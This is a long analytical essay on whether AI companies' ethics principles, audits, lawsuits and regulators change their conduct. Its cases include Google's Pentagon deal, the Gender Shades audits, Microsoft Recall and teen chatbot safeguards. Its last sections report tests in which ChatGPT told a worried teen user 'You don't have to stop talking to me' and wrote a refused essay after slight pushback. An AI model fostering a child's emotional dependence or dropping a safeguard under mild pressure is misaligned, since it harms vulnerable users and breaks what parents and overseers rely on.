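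Google's contract with the Pentagon states that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to legal experts, this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, a legal institute, read the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that interfere with lawful uses. Google also can't see what the Pentagon asks Gemini, because classified networks aren't connected to the public internet.

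Google said it was proud to support national security alongside other leading companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). It has also said it checks public-sector contracts against its AI principles.

The 2018 limits might not have stopped this deal. Gemini's principal purpose isn't to injure anyone, and Google had already sold cloud services to the Pentagon under them. But the limits would have made the deal much more awkward to defend, because the contract explicitly allows for AI that selects targets under human oversight.

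### Why the second protest failed

The 2026 letter gathered about 1,000 signatures, a quarter as many as the Maven letter, although the workforce had roughly doubled. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' position. She also said that after Maven, Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues didn't know about the deal. Google's rivals had accepted similar terms, so management could argue that refusing would put the company at a disadvantage.

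Alex Turner tried a different approach. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms that would have let Google make a counteroffer. According to his essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Hassabis told him to send it to two senior policy staff, who did nothing with it before Google signed. Turner then resigned. This is only his account, but it suggests that even a detailed alternative got little attention.

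He also tried to hold Hassabis and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to their personal 2018 pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis stayed after the deal. Dean had left Google by early August 2026, but no public evidence connects his departure to the Pentagon. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that at least two more DeepMind researchers resigned in October, and that one of them, Andreas Kirsch, told the BBC that Google's oversight of military uses was not meaningful or sufficient. The deal remains in place despite these objections.

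### OpenAI drops a ban, and Anthropic drops a promise to stop

Google wrote its limits during a backlash, but many AI companies publish limits without facing one. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses in its ordinary customer terms. Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 as a precaution against catastrophic risks.

In January 2024 OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. It kept a ban on using its services to harm people or to develop or use weapons. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules that applied everywhere. It also said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with the Pentagon's research agency. Critics replied that the old ban was already clear. An army can use a chatbot to plan operations or organise supplies without asking it to design a weapon, and the new wording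 no longer plainly prohibits that.

By the end of that year, OpenAI was working with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones. The old ban would have ruled out this major military partnership, but OpenAI had changed the rule before it could do so.

Anthropic had promised in its policy to hold back a model, or stop training it, if the company's safety measures couldn't keep up with the model's abilities. The policy did affect a release in May 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. But adding protections was a much smaller sacrifice than cancelling the launch would have been.

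In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development on its own whenever it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It added a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, the world might end up less safe. Critics objected that a promise to stop matters precisely when there is competitive pressure. Anthropic may be right about the effect of stopping alone, but then the original promise was much weaker than it sounded.

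That same week, Anthropic refused to drop a different set of limits. Its Pentagon contract ruled out lethal autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had demanded that it accept all lawful uses instead. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. By September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

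This is the clearest case of an AI company keeping a limit at a known and serious cost. Anthropic lost a contract worth up to $200 million, and the Pentagon's first, broader threat could have driven away many of its business customers. But Anthropic could survive without the Pentagon much more easily than it could survive a long pause in training new models while its rivals kept going. That may be why it kept this limit but gave up its commitment on pausing.

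### Sixteen companies and the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of AI companies' promises. In 2023, fifteen companies agreed to eight commitments negotiated with the US government, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and researching their risks to society.

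The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. A company scored a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator, so leaks, news reports and outside tests didn't count. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

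The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13.3%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the scores it reports for individual companies work out at 17%.)

These scores measure what companies disclose, not what they do or release. A zero for security could mean that a company has poor security, or that it has good security but withholds the details because they could help thieves. The companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments, so many companies could score badly without breaking a promise.

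Some points were also easy to get. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically passed the indicators on watermarking audio and images, which helped raise the average score for that commitment to 92%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them.

The indicator closest to release decisions was whether a company empowered its trust and safety teams. Only Google and Inflection scored a point for it, partly because they described safety assessments as part of their launch process. OpenAI had the highest overall score but didn't get this point. A company could therefore do very well in this study without showing that its safety staff had ever delayed a product.

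The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour, because it has no scores from before 2023. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that followed. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices were already closer to what they promised. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme showed the opposite pattern, attracting dirtier companies, but both patterns make the effect of signing equally hard to isolate.

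### Reading a code of ethics

Reading their company's principles may not be enough to improve engineers' decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested a similar idea in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to respond to 11 short ethical scenarios, and told some of them to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body. These participants' answers did not differ observably from those of a control group.

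Despite its limits, the experiment is a good reason to doubt that a company can change its products just by asking staff to read a page of principles. It tested how people answered a questionnaire rather than what they shipped, and 168 people are too few to rule out a small effect. Some participants may also have known the right answers without the code, which would have left it little room to improve their responses.

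It provides much less evidence about rules that somebody enforces. The staff who debated Google's lending project had a procedure for examining it and a published reason to refuse it, whether or not reading the principles had made them better people.

### Is a rule that can change better than no rule?

Defenders of published principles argue that a rule is useful even if the company later weakens it, because outsiders can see the change and object. An archived copy of Google's old page let critics list exactly what the company had removed in February 2025.

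However, public attention didn't lead either company to restore its rule. Google kept its new principles despite criticism from employees and human rights groups. OpenAI's 2024 change attracted attention only after The Intercept noticed the missing words, and OpenAI didn't restore them.

Public objections had more effect on OpenAI's classified deal with the Pentagon in early 2026. OpenAI had said it supported Anthropic's limits, then signed a contract that critics thought fell short of them. Customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Bullock thought the published terms offered some guarantee against mass domestic surveillance that Google's contract lacked, although OpenAI had released only part of its contract.

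The boycott threatened OpenAI's income, while Google faced mostly letters and resignations. Critics can use a public standard to show that a company has broken its word, but they still need a way to penalize the company for it.

When a company can revise a promise, it can also let down the people who rely on it. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune described being proud for years of "doing AI for good", then discovering that the military might use the same work to hurt people. Google benefited from its promise while recruiting such people and calming its critics, then dropped it when military work became more attractive.

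Companies could make their principles harder to abandon by announcing changes several months in advance and publishing the number of contracts they refuse under each rule. Employees and customers could then object before a change took effect, and outsiders could see whether a rule had led the company to turn down work. Google had no duty to warn anyone before it deleted its limits on weapons and surveillance, but OpenAI's agreement with California prevents it from quietly weakening its safety committee.

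## What changes when the pressure is aimed at the product itself?

Critics can also say what is wrong with a product instead of arguing about who reviews it. In 2018 two researchers published the error rates of face-analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, and by the end of June all three had released more accurate versions. Amazon stopped selling face recognition to police in 2020 after a two-year campaign. Microsoft rebuilt a Windows feature after security researchers showed in 2024 how easily an intruder could read its data. Outsiders can verify these changes much more easily than anything an ethics council has achieved, but most of them cost the companies little.

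### The Gender Shades audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that label a face as male or female. Earlier test collections contained few dark-skinned people, which could hide errors. In the two that the researchers checked, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin. They made a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist placed each person on a six-point scale of skin types, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the rest as darker.

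In April and May 2017 they found these error rates:

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Megvii's Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The software chooses between two answers, so random guessing would be wrong about half the time. IBM's and Megvii's products did only moderately better than that on darker-skinned women. Their overall accuracy, however, was 88% and 90%, high enough that the companies could have used those figures to sell them.

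The gap remained when Buolamwini and Gebru looked only at South Africa, where the portraits were consistent and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. They checked this because the African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses, which might have explained the gap. All of Microsoft's errors in South Africa involved darker-skinned women. Facial shapes or hairstyles that were rare in the companies' training data could also have contributed, so Buolamwini and Gebru didn't conclude that skin colour alone caused the errors.

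### What the named companies did

The researchers sent their paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017, about seven weeks before the first press coverage. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies the first audit hadn't named, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos.

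| Company | Named in first audit? | Error for darker women, 2017 | Error for darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The collection includes about 270 darker-skinned women, so Microsoft's software went from misclassifying about 56 of them to about 4. The named companies' overall error rates also fell by 6 to 8 percentage points, so they didn't have to make the software worse for anyone else.

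This is close to a natural experiment, in which researchers compare groups that they didn't assign. Buolamwini and Gebru chose large companies with public demonstrations of their software, and didn't plan to study the effect of naming them. Amazon and Kairos, which they didn't name, therefore serve as a rough comparison group.

Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so either company could have been improving as quickly as the named companies from a worse start. That is unlikely for Amazon. The named companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. If Amazon's had fallen by the same amount, it would have started between 49% and 62%, about as bad as guessing or worse. General progress in the industry therefore probably doesn't explain most of the named companies' improvement. The argument is weaker for Kairos, whose error rate would have started between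 40% and 53%.

The two groups also differed in other ways. Kairos is much smaller than Microsoft or IBM, and its chief executive had responded publicly to the first audit, so the audit had some effect on the company. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, was already criticising Amazon for selling face recognition to police.

IBM and Megvii improved their products without first announcing a new procedure. IBM released its new version three months before publishing its AI principles. Megvii said little about the audit in English, yet its error rate for darker-skinned women fell the most. Microsoft's case is less clear, because it announced an internal AI ethics committee about three months before its update, and the committee may have helped.

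IBM responded first and supplied new results for the researchers' conference talk, but it ended up with the worst figures of the three companies. It reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, while the follow-up audit found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident, and the auditors counted every answer. Without the second audit, the public would have had only IBM's figure.

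IBM's copy also suggests that companies could tune their products to the audit. The auditors hadn't shared their photographs, but anyone could build a similar set from the official portraits on parliamentary websites. Better results on those portraits may not carry over to ordinary photographs.

They don't carry over to every use of face recognition. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, most of which checked whether two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. A false match is more serious than a wrong gender label because it can get someone arrested.

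The attempt to fix the bias also created a new problem. IBM built a more varied collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, but the people in them had never agreed to help train face recognition. In an audit of error rates, using these photographs could only count in IBM's favor, though an ethics reviewer with a broader remit might have objected to it.

*Gender Shades* has become a model for later audits. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites it as evidence that public testing, with results broken down by group, can lead companies to improve. The 2026 paper tests image generators from Google and OpenAI for bias by gender and skin tone.

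### Four days in June 2020

Raji and Buolamwini named Amazon in their January 2019 follow-up. Amazon disputed the findings and kept offering Rekognition, its face recognition software, to police. Many critics thought police shouldn't have the software at all, so making it more accurate wouldn't have satisfied them.

In May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests spread across the United States. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis software (Meyer, 2020, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*). Two days later Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition. The ACLU (2020) said it had revealed Amazon's sales to police two years earlier and had led a campaign against them since. On 11 June Microsoft's president, Brad Smith,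 said the company wouldn't sell the technology to police until the country had a national law governing it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Three competitors changed course in four days, so the protests almost certainly determined the timing. The earlier audits and the ACLU's campaign had given protesters and politicians a specific demand to make. IBM's announcement also pressured the other two, since reporters could ask why they hadn't followed.

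The companies gave up very little. Smith said Microsoft had not been selling face recognition to police. IBM planned to keep supporting existing customers, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*. Amazon did have police customers, but they may not have brought in much money. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, the best-known user of Rekognition, paid about $7 a month for its searches in 2019, according to The Washington Post.

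### Which withdrawals lasted

Amazon's moratorium was still in force in May 2026, almost five years after it was due to end. The moratorium, set out in the service terms of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, bars police departments from using Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations, though they can still use it to find missing people. AWS also sets conditions for any "Law Enforcement Agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations, such as having a trained person examine the evidence before acting on a match. Amazon would have little need for these conditions if the moratorium covered every such agency, and one of the public disclosures it offers as a model comes from the FBI. The moratorium therefore probably doesn't apply to federal investigators.

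The reach of Amazon's pledge outside the United States is disputed. A former employee, Charles Forrest, alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon had sold Rekognition to police in the UK. Amazon said it had kept its pledge, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

Microsoft's ban on sales to American police also survived into 2026. Customers must accept it before they can set up the company's face service, according to Microsoft's *What is the Azure Face service?* The ban does not cover foreign police. In 2024 Microsoft added limits to Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. Quartz reported that Microsoft banned American police from using the service for face recognition, and police everywhere from using it to identify people in real time through mobile cameras in uncontrolled settings. Microsoft also refused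 a California police department that wanted real-time face recognition on body and dashboard cameras, according to Biometric Update.

IBM followed the wording of its promise more clearly than its spirit. Wilding reported in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that the company signed a £54.7 million contract in 2023 to build a biometrics platform for Britain's Home Office. The government's procurement notice on Find a Tender includes a stage that adds face matching for immigration and prepares for police to use it. IBM said the platform wasn't general-purpose software, wouldn't be used for mass surveillance and couldn't process video. But the platform compares one face with a whole database, which IBM said in September 2020 was the kind of face recognition most likely to lead to mass surveillance and racial profiling.

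Meta's withdrawal was larger but less durable. In November 2021 it said it would shut down Facebook's system for recognising people in photographs and delete the face templates of more than a billion users. SiliconANGLE (2022) counted Meta among the companies that had taken the controversy seriously, though Meta had also agreed to pay $650 million to settle an Illinois lawsuit over the feature. In October 2024 Meta began testing face recognition again, to catch scam advertisements that used celebrities' faces and to help people recover their accounts. These uses are narrower than photo tagging, and Meta said it would delete the face data after a single comparison. In February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta was planning to put face recognition in its smart glasses, which would revive many of the old objections.

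Police may not be scanning fewer faces as a result. Specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI and NEC never joined the withdrawal, so a police department that lost access to Rekognition could buy another system.

### Emotion recognition, where a procedure helped

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire tools designed to infer people's emotions, gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and makeup. It closed them to new customers that day and gave existing customers a year to stop using them. Microsoft said that experts didn't agree on what emotions are and that facial expressions don't reliably reveal them across regions and groups of people.

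*Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for 'Responsible A.I.'* (Hill, 2022) reports that activists and academics had been making similar arguments for years, and that Microsoft acknowledged some of their criticisms. But outside criticism was not the only cause. Fortune (2022) reported that Microsoft made these changes to bring its products into line with a new internal Responsible AI Standard, which it had spent two years working on. This is one of the better examples of a written policy removing features that customers could already buy.

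Microsoft later softened the decision. By 2026 it described only emotion and gender as retired. Customers with a "responsible use case" could apply to use the other five, although in 2022 Microsoft had planned to keep them only for accessibility tools, such as its Seeing AI app for blind people. It also kept face recognition for approved customers such as Uber, which was using it to check that drivers matched their accounts.

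Microsoft removed gender classification, the feature Buolamwini and Gebru had tested, from its service four years after nearly eliminating the feature's errors. IBM had already withdrawn its version. The audit had measured how often the software guessed wrong, which couldn't settle whether a company should sell software that guesses people's gender.

### Microsoft Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a main selling point of a new line of Windows computers that would go on sale four weeks later. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds and makes the contents searchable, so users can find a half-remembered recipe or message. The screenshots stay on the computer, but they can include bank details, medical letters and private conversations.

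Security researchers who tried an early version found that Recall kept the text from these pictures in a database that other software could read once the user had logged in. One of them, Alexander Hagenah, published a free tool called TotalRecall that copied and searched the data. Malicious software on the computer could have done the same.

On 7 June Microsoft said Recall would stay off unless users turned it on. It also promised to encrypt the database and require a face scan, fingerprint or PIN to open it. Six days later it dropped Recall from the computers' launch. In September it described a more thorough redesign, which processed the data in an isolated part of the system, filtered out passwords and card numbers, and let users remove Recall. Volunteer testers received it in November, and Microsoft began the general release in April 2025, about ten months late.

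This is a strong case by the five questions for judging a reform. Microsoft had a working feature and a public launch date, and within a month of the announcement it had changed the design and abandoned the date. Researchers could also test the new version themselves.

Microsoft was under pressure for other reasons too. In April 2024 an American government review had blamed it for avoidable security failures that let Chinese hackers into officials' email. On 3 May chief executive Satya Nadella told staff to put security ahead of new features when the two conflicted. Microsoft announced Recall 17 days later with its data still exposed. The memo probably came too late to affect the design, but Microsoft could still have delayed the announcement. The memo may have made managers readier to listen once researchers had demonstrated the problem. Brad Smith was testifying to Congress about Microsoft's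 security on the day the company dropped Recall from the launch.

Tom's Hardware found in December 2024 that the test version of the redesigned Recall still saved some card numbers despite the filter. The switch to opt-in protects only the computer's owner. Private messages from other people can still end up in the screenshots without the senders' consent. For this reason, the messaging app Signal began blocking Recall from capturing its Windows version in May 2025.

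### Why these demands were easier to meet

A company can hardly dispute an error rate of 35%, and its engineers know when they have reduced it. TotalRecall was even more persuasive because anyone with a suitable computer could run it and see the data. But when OpenAI's well-being council warned that users might become emotionally dependent on an erotic chatbot, managers could reasonably disagree about how many people would be harmed and how badly.

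Auditors also didn't need the companies' permission. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii offered their software to outside developers, so researchers could send it photographs and record the results, then repeat the test a year later. Members of an advisory council usually see only what the company shows them, and they may not be free to discuss it publicly.

Naming several companies at once probably helped too, because it put them in competition, which an internal adviser can't do. Once IBM had released a better version, Microsoft and Megvii risked looking careless to any customer who compared the three.

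It also matters whether critics name a specific feature. Anyone can read Amazon's terms and see whether police departments are still barred from comparing faces, but a promise to develop face recognition "responsibly" would be almost impossible to check. IBM's Home Office contract shows how much latitude the words "general purpose" can give a company.

But a precise demand doesn't work if the company would have to give up too much to meet it. Google employees were equally precise when they asked the company to refuse its 2026 Pentagon deal, but Google wanted the military business. By contrast, companies that paused face recognition gave up a small market, and better gender classification made a product more attractive to customers. Recall was more important to Microsoft, but the company could meet the security researchers' demands and still keep it. Critics who wanted Microsoft to abandon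 the idea of recording people's screens got a delay and the option to turn the feature off.

### An unfair comparison?

Defenders of ethics councils can object that councils and audits deal with different kinds of problems. A company doesn't need a council to recognize that a one-in-three error rate is too high. It is more likely to consult one on questions that no test can settle, such as whether police should have a drone armed with a Taser. A council that handles only such questions will have fewer clear successes than an auditor who chooses a fault because it is easy to measure.

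The objection is a good one and also applies to the examples. People remember *Gender Shades* and Recall because the companies responded. Many other researchers have reported faults in AI products and received only a polite reply or none, and nobody has counted how often that happens. Public criticism could succeed much less often than these cases suggest.

But it doesn't excuse every failure of internal review. Recall's exposed database was an ordinary security fault that a competent reviewer could have found by opening the file. Microsoft's reviewers either missed it or failed to get it fixed before the announcement.

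A fairer test would compare the two on the same problem. Face recognition for police comes close, since Axon followed its ethics board's advice a year before the protests pushed IBM, Amazon and Microsoft to act. The board got results sooner, but the public campaign's results have been more durable so far. Amazon and Microsoft still had their bans in 2026, after Axon had begun its Edmonton trial. However, Axon depends on police customers, so holding back permanently would cost it far more than it costs Amazon or Microsoft.

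## Do lawsuits and regulators change more than voluntary reforms?

Critics of face recognition got results most easily where a company had little to lose by agreeing. Lawsuits and official investigations can make refusing expensive. Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta faced similar criticism over chatbots for teenagers but different legal pressure, which allows a rough comparison.

Character.AI made the largest concession. In November 2025, after several lawsuits and questions from regulators, it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. No advisory council has publicly won as large a concession from an AI company. OpenAI also faced lawsuits and investigations, but it kept teenagers on ChatGPT and added safeguards, several of which failed when outsiders tested them.

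### Character.AI gives up open-ended chat

Character.AI lets people create and talk to invented characters. In October 2024, the company was sued by the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide after forming attachments to the company's chatbots. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the company introduced measures against sexual conversations with minors on the same day. Such measures take more than a day to build, so the company had probably prepared them earlier, perhaps because it knew that a lawsuit or a news story was coming.

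By December the company faced a second lawsuit. It said it had spent the past month developing a separate model for teenagers that would steer them away from sensitive or suggestive content, according to RetailWire. CBS News reported that it also added a notice after an hour of use and a pop-up directing users who mentioned suicide to a crisis line. It promised parental controls for early 2025. Until then, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024), parents had no clear way to find out that a child was using the app. The parents of all three teenagers in the two lawsuits said they hadn't known their children were using it.

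The company started work on the teenage model after Setzer's family sued, so the lawsuit and the publicity around it are a likely cause. But these measures still let a 14-year-old spend every evening talking to the same character.

Character.AI made its main change a year after the first lawsuit. On 29 October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). In the meantime, it limited them to two hours a day. About 10% of its 20 million users were minors, so roughly two million people lost the app's main feature. They could still use other features, and the company talked of letting them make images and videos, according to Futurism. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists the restriction as in force from the promised date.

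Character.AI said it had received questions from regulators and seen news reports about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (SiliconANGLE (2025)). Better filters won't solve the problem if it comes from having long conversations with an AI companion at all. The company had spent the previous year improving its filters, so this was a considerable change of position.

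That explanation didn't mention the lawsuits, but this is weak evidence that they didn't matter, because a company defending itself in court has good reason not to suggest that the people suing it were right. The timing is more informative. The company kept its most popular feature open to minors through a year of bad publicity and closed it to them after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened its chatbot inquiry. The FTC doesn't deserve all the credit, though, because the lawsuits, the press and the parents' campaign were also adding pressure.

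It's less clear how well the age limit works. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child safety advocates praised the decision but that the planned age checks raised questions. ParentsTogether, a campaign group, complained that the company hadn't explained how it would enforce the limit. If many teenagers have told the app they are adults, the two million figure is an undercount, and the teenagers it misses are the most likely to keep chatting.

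The company's legal trouble continued after it gave up the feature. Kentucky sued it in 2026, in the first state action against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Withdrawing a feature can limit future claims, but the company can still be liable for what happened before the withdrawal.

### OpenAI adds safeguards instead

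OpenAI would have lost a similar share of its users by excluding minors, so the size of the loss doesn't explain why the two companies acted differently. A likelier reason is that teenagers also use ChatGPT for schoolwork, which OpenAI can defend much more easily than conversations with an AI girlfriend. OpenAI could also better afford to fight lawsuits.

In late August 2025, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his death, and, according to the Arizona Attorney General, 44 state attorneys general warned AI companies to stop hurting children. On 2 September, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It said it had begun work on tools for families earlier that year, so the lawsuit may have sped up the controls rather than prompted them.

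OpenAI delivered the parental controls on 29 September. A parent could link an account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT wouldn't work, and switch off features such as voice and image generation. If OpenAI's software detected possible self-harm, a small team would review the case and alert the parent if it saw signs of acute distress (OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025)). The teenager had to agree to the link and could undo it, but OpenAI would then notify the parent.

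These controls help only the families that set them up. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, argues in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls on social media haven't helped most families because people don't understand or adopt them. Common Sense Media (2025) found in October that ChatGPT's guardrails had improved but still rated it "High Risk". A month later, Common Sense Media (2025) reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI all failed to respond reliably to common mental health conditions in young people. Their companies faced very different legal troubles but shared this weakness, which suggests that lawsuits alone hadn't fixed it by then.

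Legal pressure on OpenAI grew in 2026. Florida sued on 1 June, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with the words "Not so" and a footnote to OpenAI's page on parental controls. Later that month, Fortune (2026) reported, several states subpoenaed the company about users' safety as it prepared to go public. In July OpenAI widened its alerts to parents. On 18 August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which turns on automatically for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its software judges to be under 18.

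OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised homework reminders, alerts about eating disorders and encouragement to take breaks. It also said that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

### Four thousand prompts

Common Sense Media's researchers had been testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts since July, so they could repeat the same prompts after the launch. They sent more than 4,000 in all, about half before and half after, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. ChatGPT's answers to those 201 prompts, on accounts registered to 13-year-olds, changed as follows:

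| What the answer included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The institute's headline finding was that ChatGPT for Teens missed more than one in four of the referrals it should have made, but ChatGPT had missed nearly as many before the launch. The referral rate fell from 77% to 74%, a difference of about six prompts that could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals, about 20 prompts, is harder to attribute to chance.

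Answers on some topics changed far more than the averages. The share naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression and rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. Before the launch, almost all of ChatGPT's answers to these prompts included a question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. Afterwards, only 13% did.

The new teenage settings may not be responsible for all of this. The institute acknowledges that any change to the underlying model between the two rounds would affect the results, and OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's everyday model in August. The effect on a teenager in distress is the same whatever the cause, but the cause matters when judging whether the reform itself backfired.

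The homework features had little effect on a student determined to avoid the work. With Study Mode off, the new reminder appeared in 91% of tests, but ChatGPT still completed all 80 assignments, compared with about 80% of them before the launch. *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a similar result from launch week, when the chatbot refused to write a journalist's essay on *The Crucible*, then wrote it after slight pushback. OpenAI replied that it was still rolling the feature out.

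ChatGPT also kept talking like a friend. Testers ran 168 prompts about relationships and growing up, and most answers were functionally the same before and after. In both rounds, ChatGPT replied "You don't have to stop talking to me" when a tester said that friends were worried about how much the tester talked to it.

Other protections worked. ChatGPT consistently refused explicit sexual roleplay, but it had done so before August too, so this can't be attributed to ChatGPT for Teens. It generally didn't help with self-harm or extreme dieting. Clinicians judged much of its advice in crises to be sound, and in some areas better than before.

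### The alerts that never came

The most worrying result concerned the alerts to parents. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for between a few minutes and an hour, but no alerts arrived. Accounts that testers had used for weeks produced four alerts. The two before the launch took three hours and three days, and the two after it came within an hour.

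According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI objected that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which it said takes roughly three hours. The institute checked and found that some accounts had been linked for less time than that and others for longer. The longer-linked accounts count against OpenAI's explanation, but the institute doesn't say how many there were.

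The institute inferred that alerts depend on how much troubling history an account has. Its tests don't establish this, because the older accounts had also been linked for much longer. A better test would be to link new accounts, wait a day and then start the same conversations. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links the accounts because she is frightened for her child won't get a warning that same night.

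The two sides also disagree about age prediction. Testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds, talked about middle school and said they were 13. After seven days and about 1,000 prompts, ChatGPT hadn't moved them to the teenage version. OpenAI told Fried that age prediction needs several signals and can take up to two weeks, with weaker protections in the meantime. The test was therefore too short to show that age prediction doesn't work, but it did show that a 13-year-old can spend a week on an adult account after telling ChatGPT her age.

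OpenAI's reply about hotlines is weaker. It said its own, larger dataset showed that ChatGPT displayed more hotline information to under-18s over the period, but that could have happened just because more teenagers talked about a crisis. To answer the institute, OpenAI would need to publish how often ChatGPT gave a hotline when the conversation called for one.

ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies it evaluates. Common Sense Media had also advised OpenAI on the 2025 parental controls. Those ties would normally make a reviewer gentler, so they give little reason to distrust a harsh verdict. The institute didn't measure how closely its raters agreed, which is a better reason for caution about small differences.

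### Eight states sue

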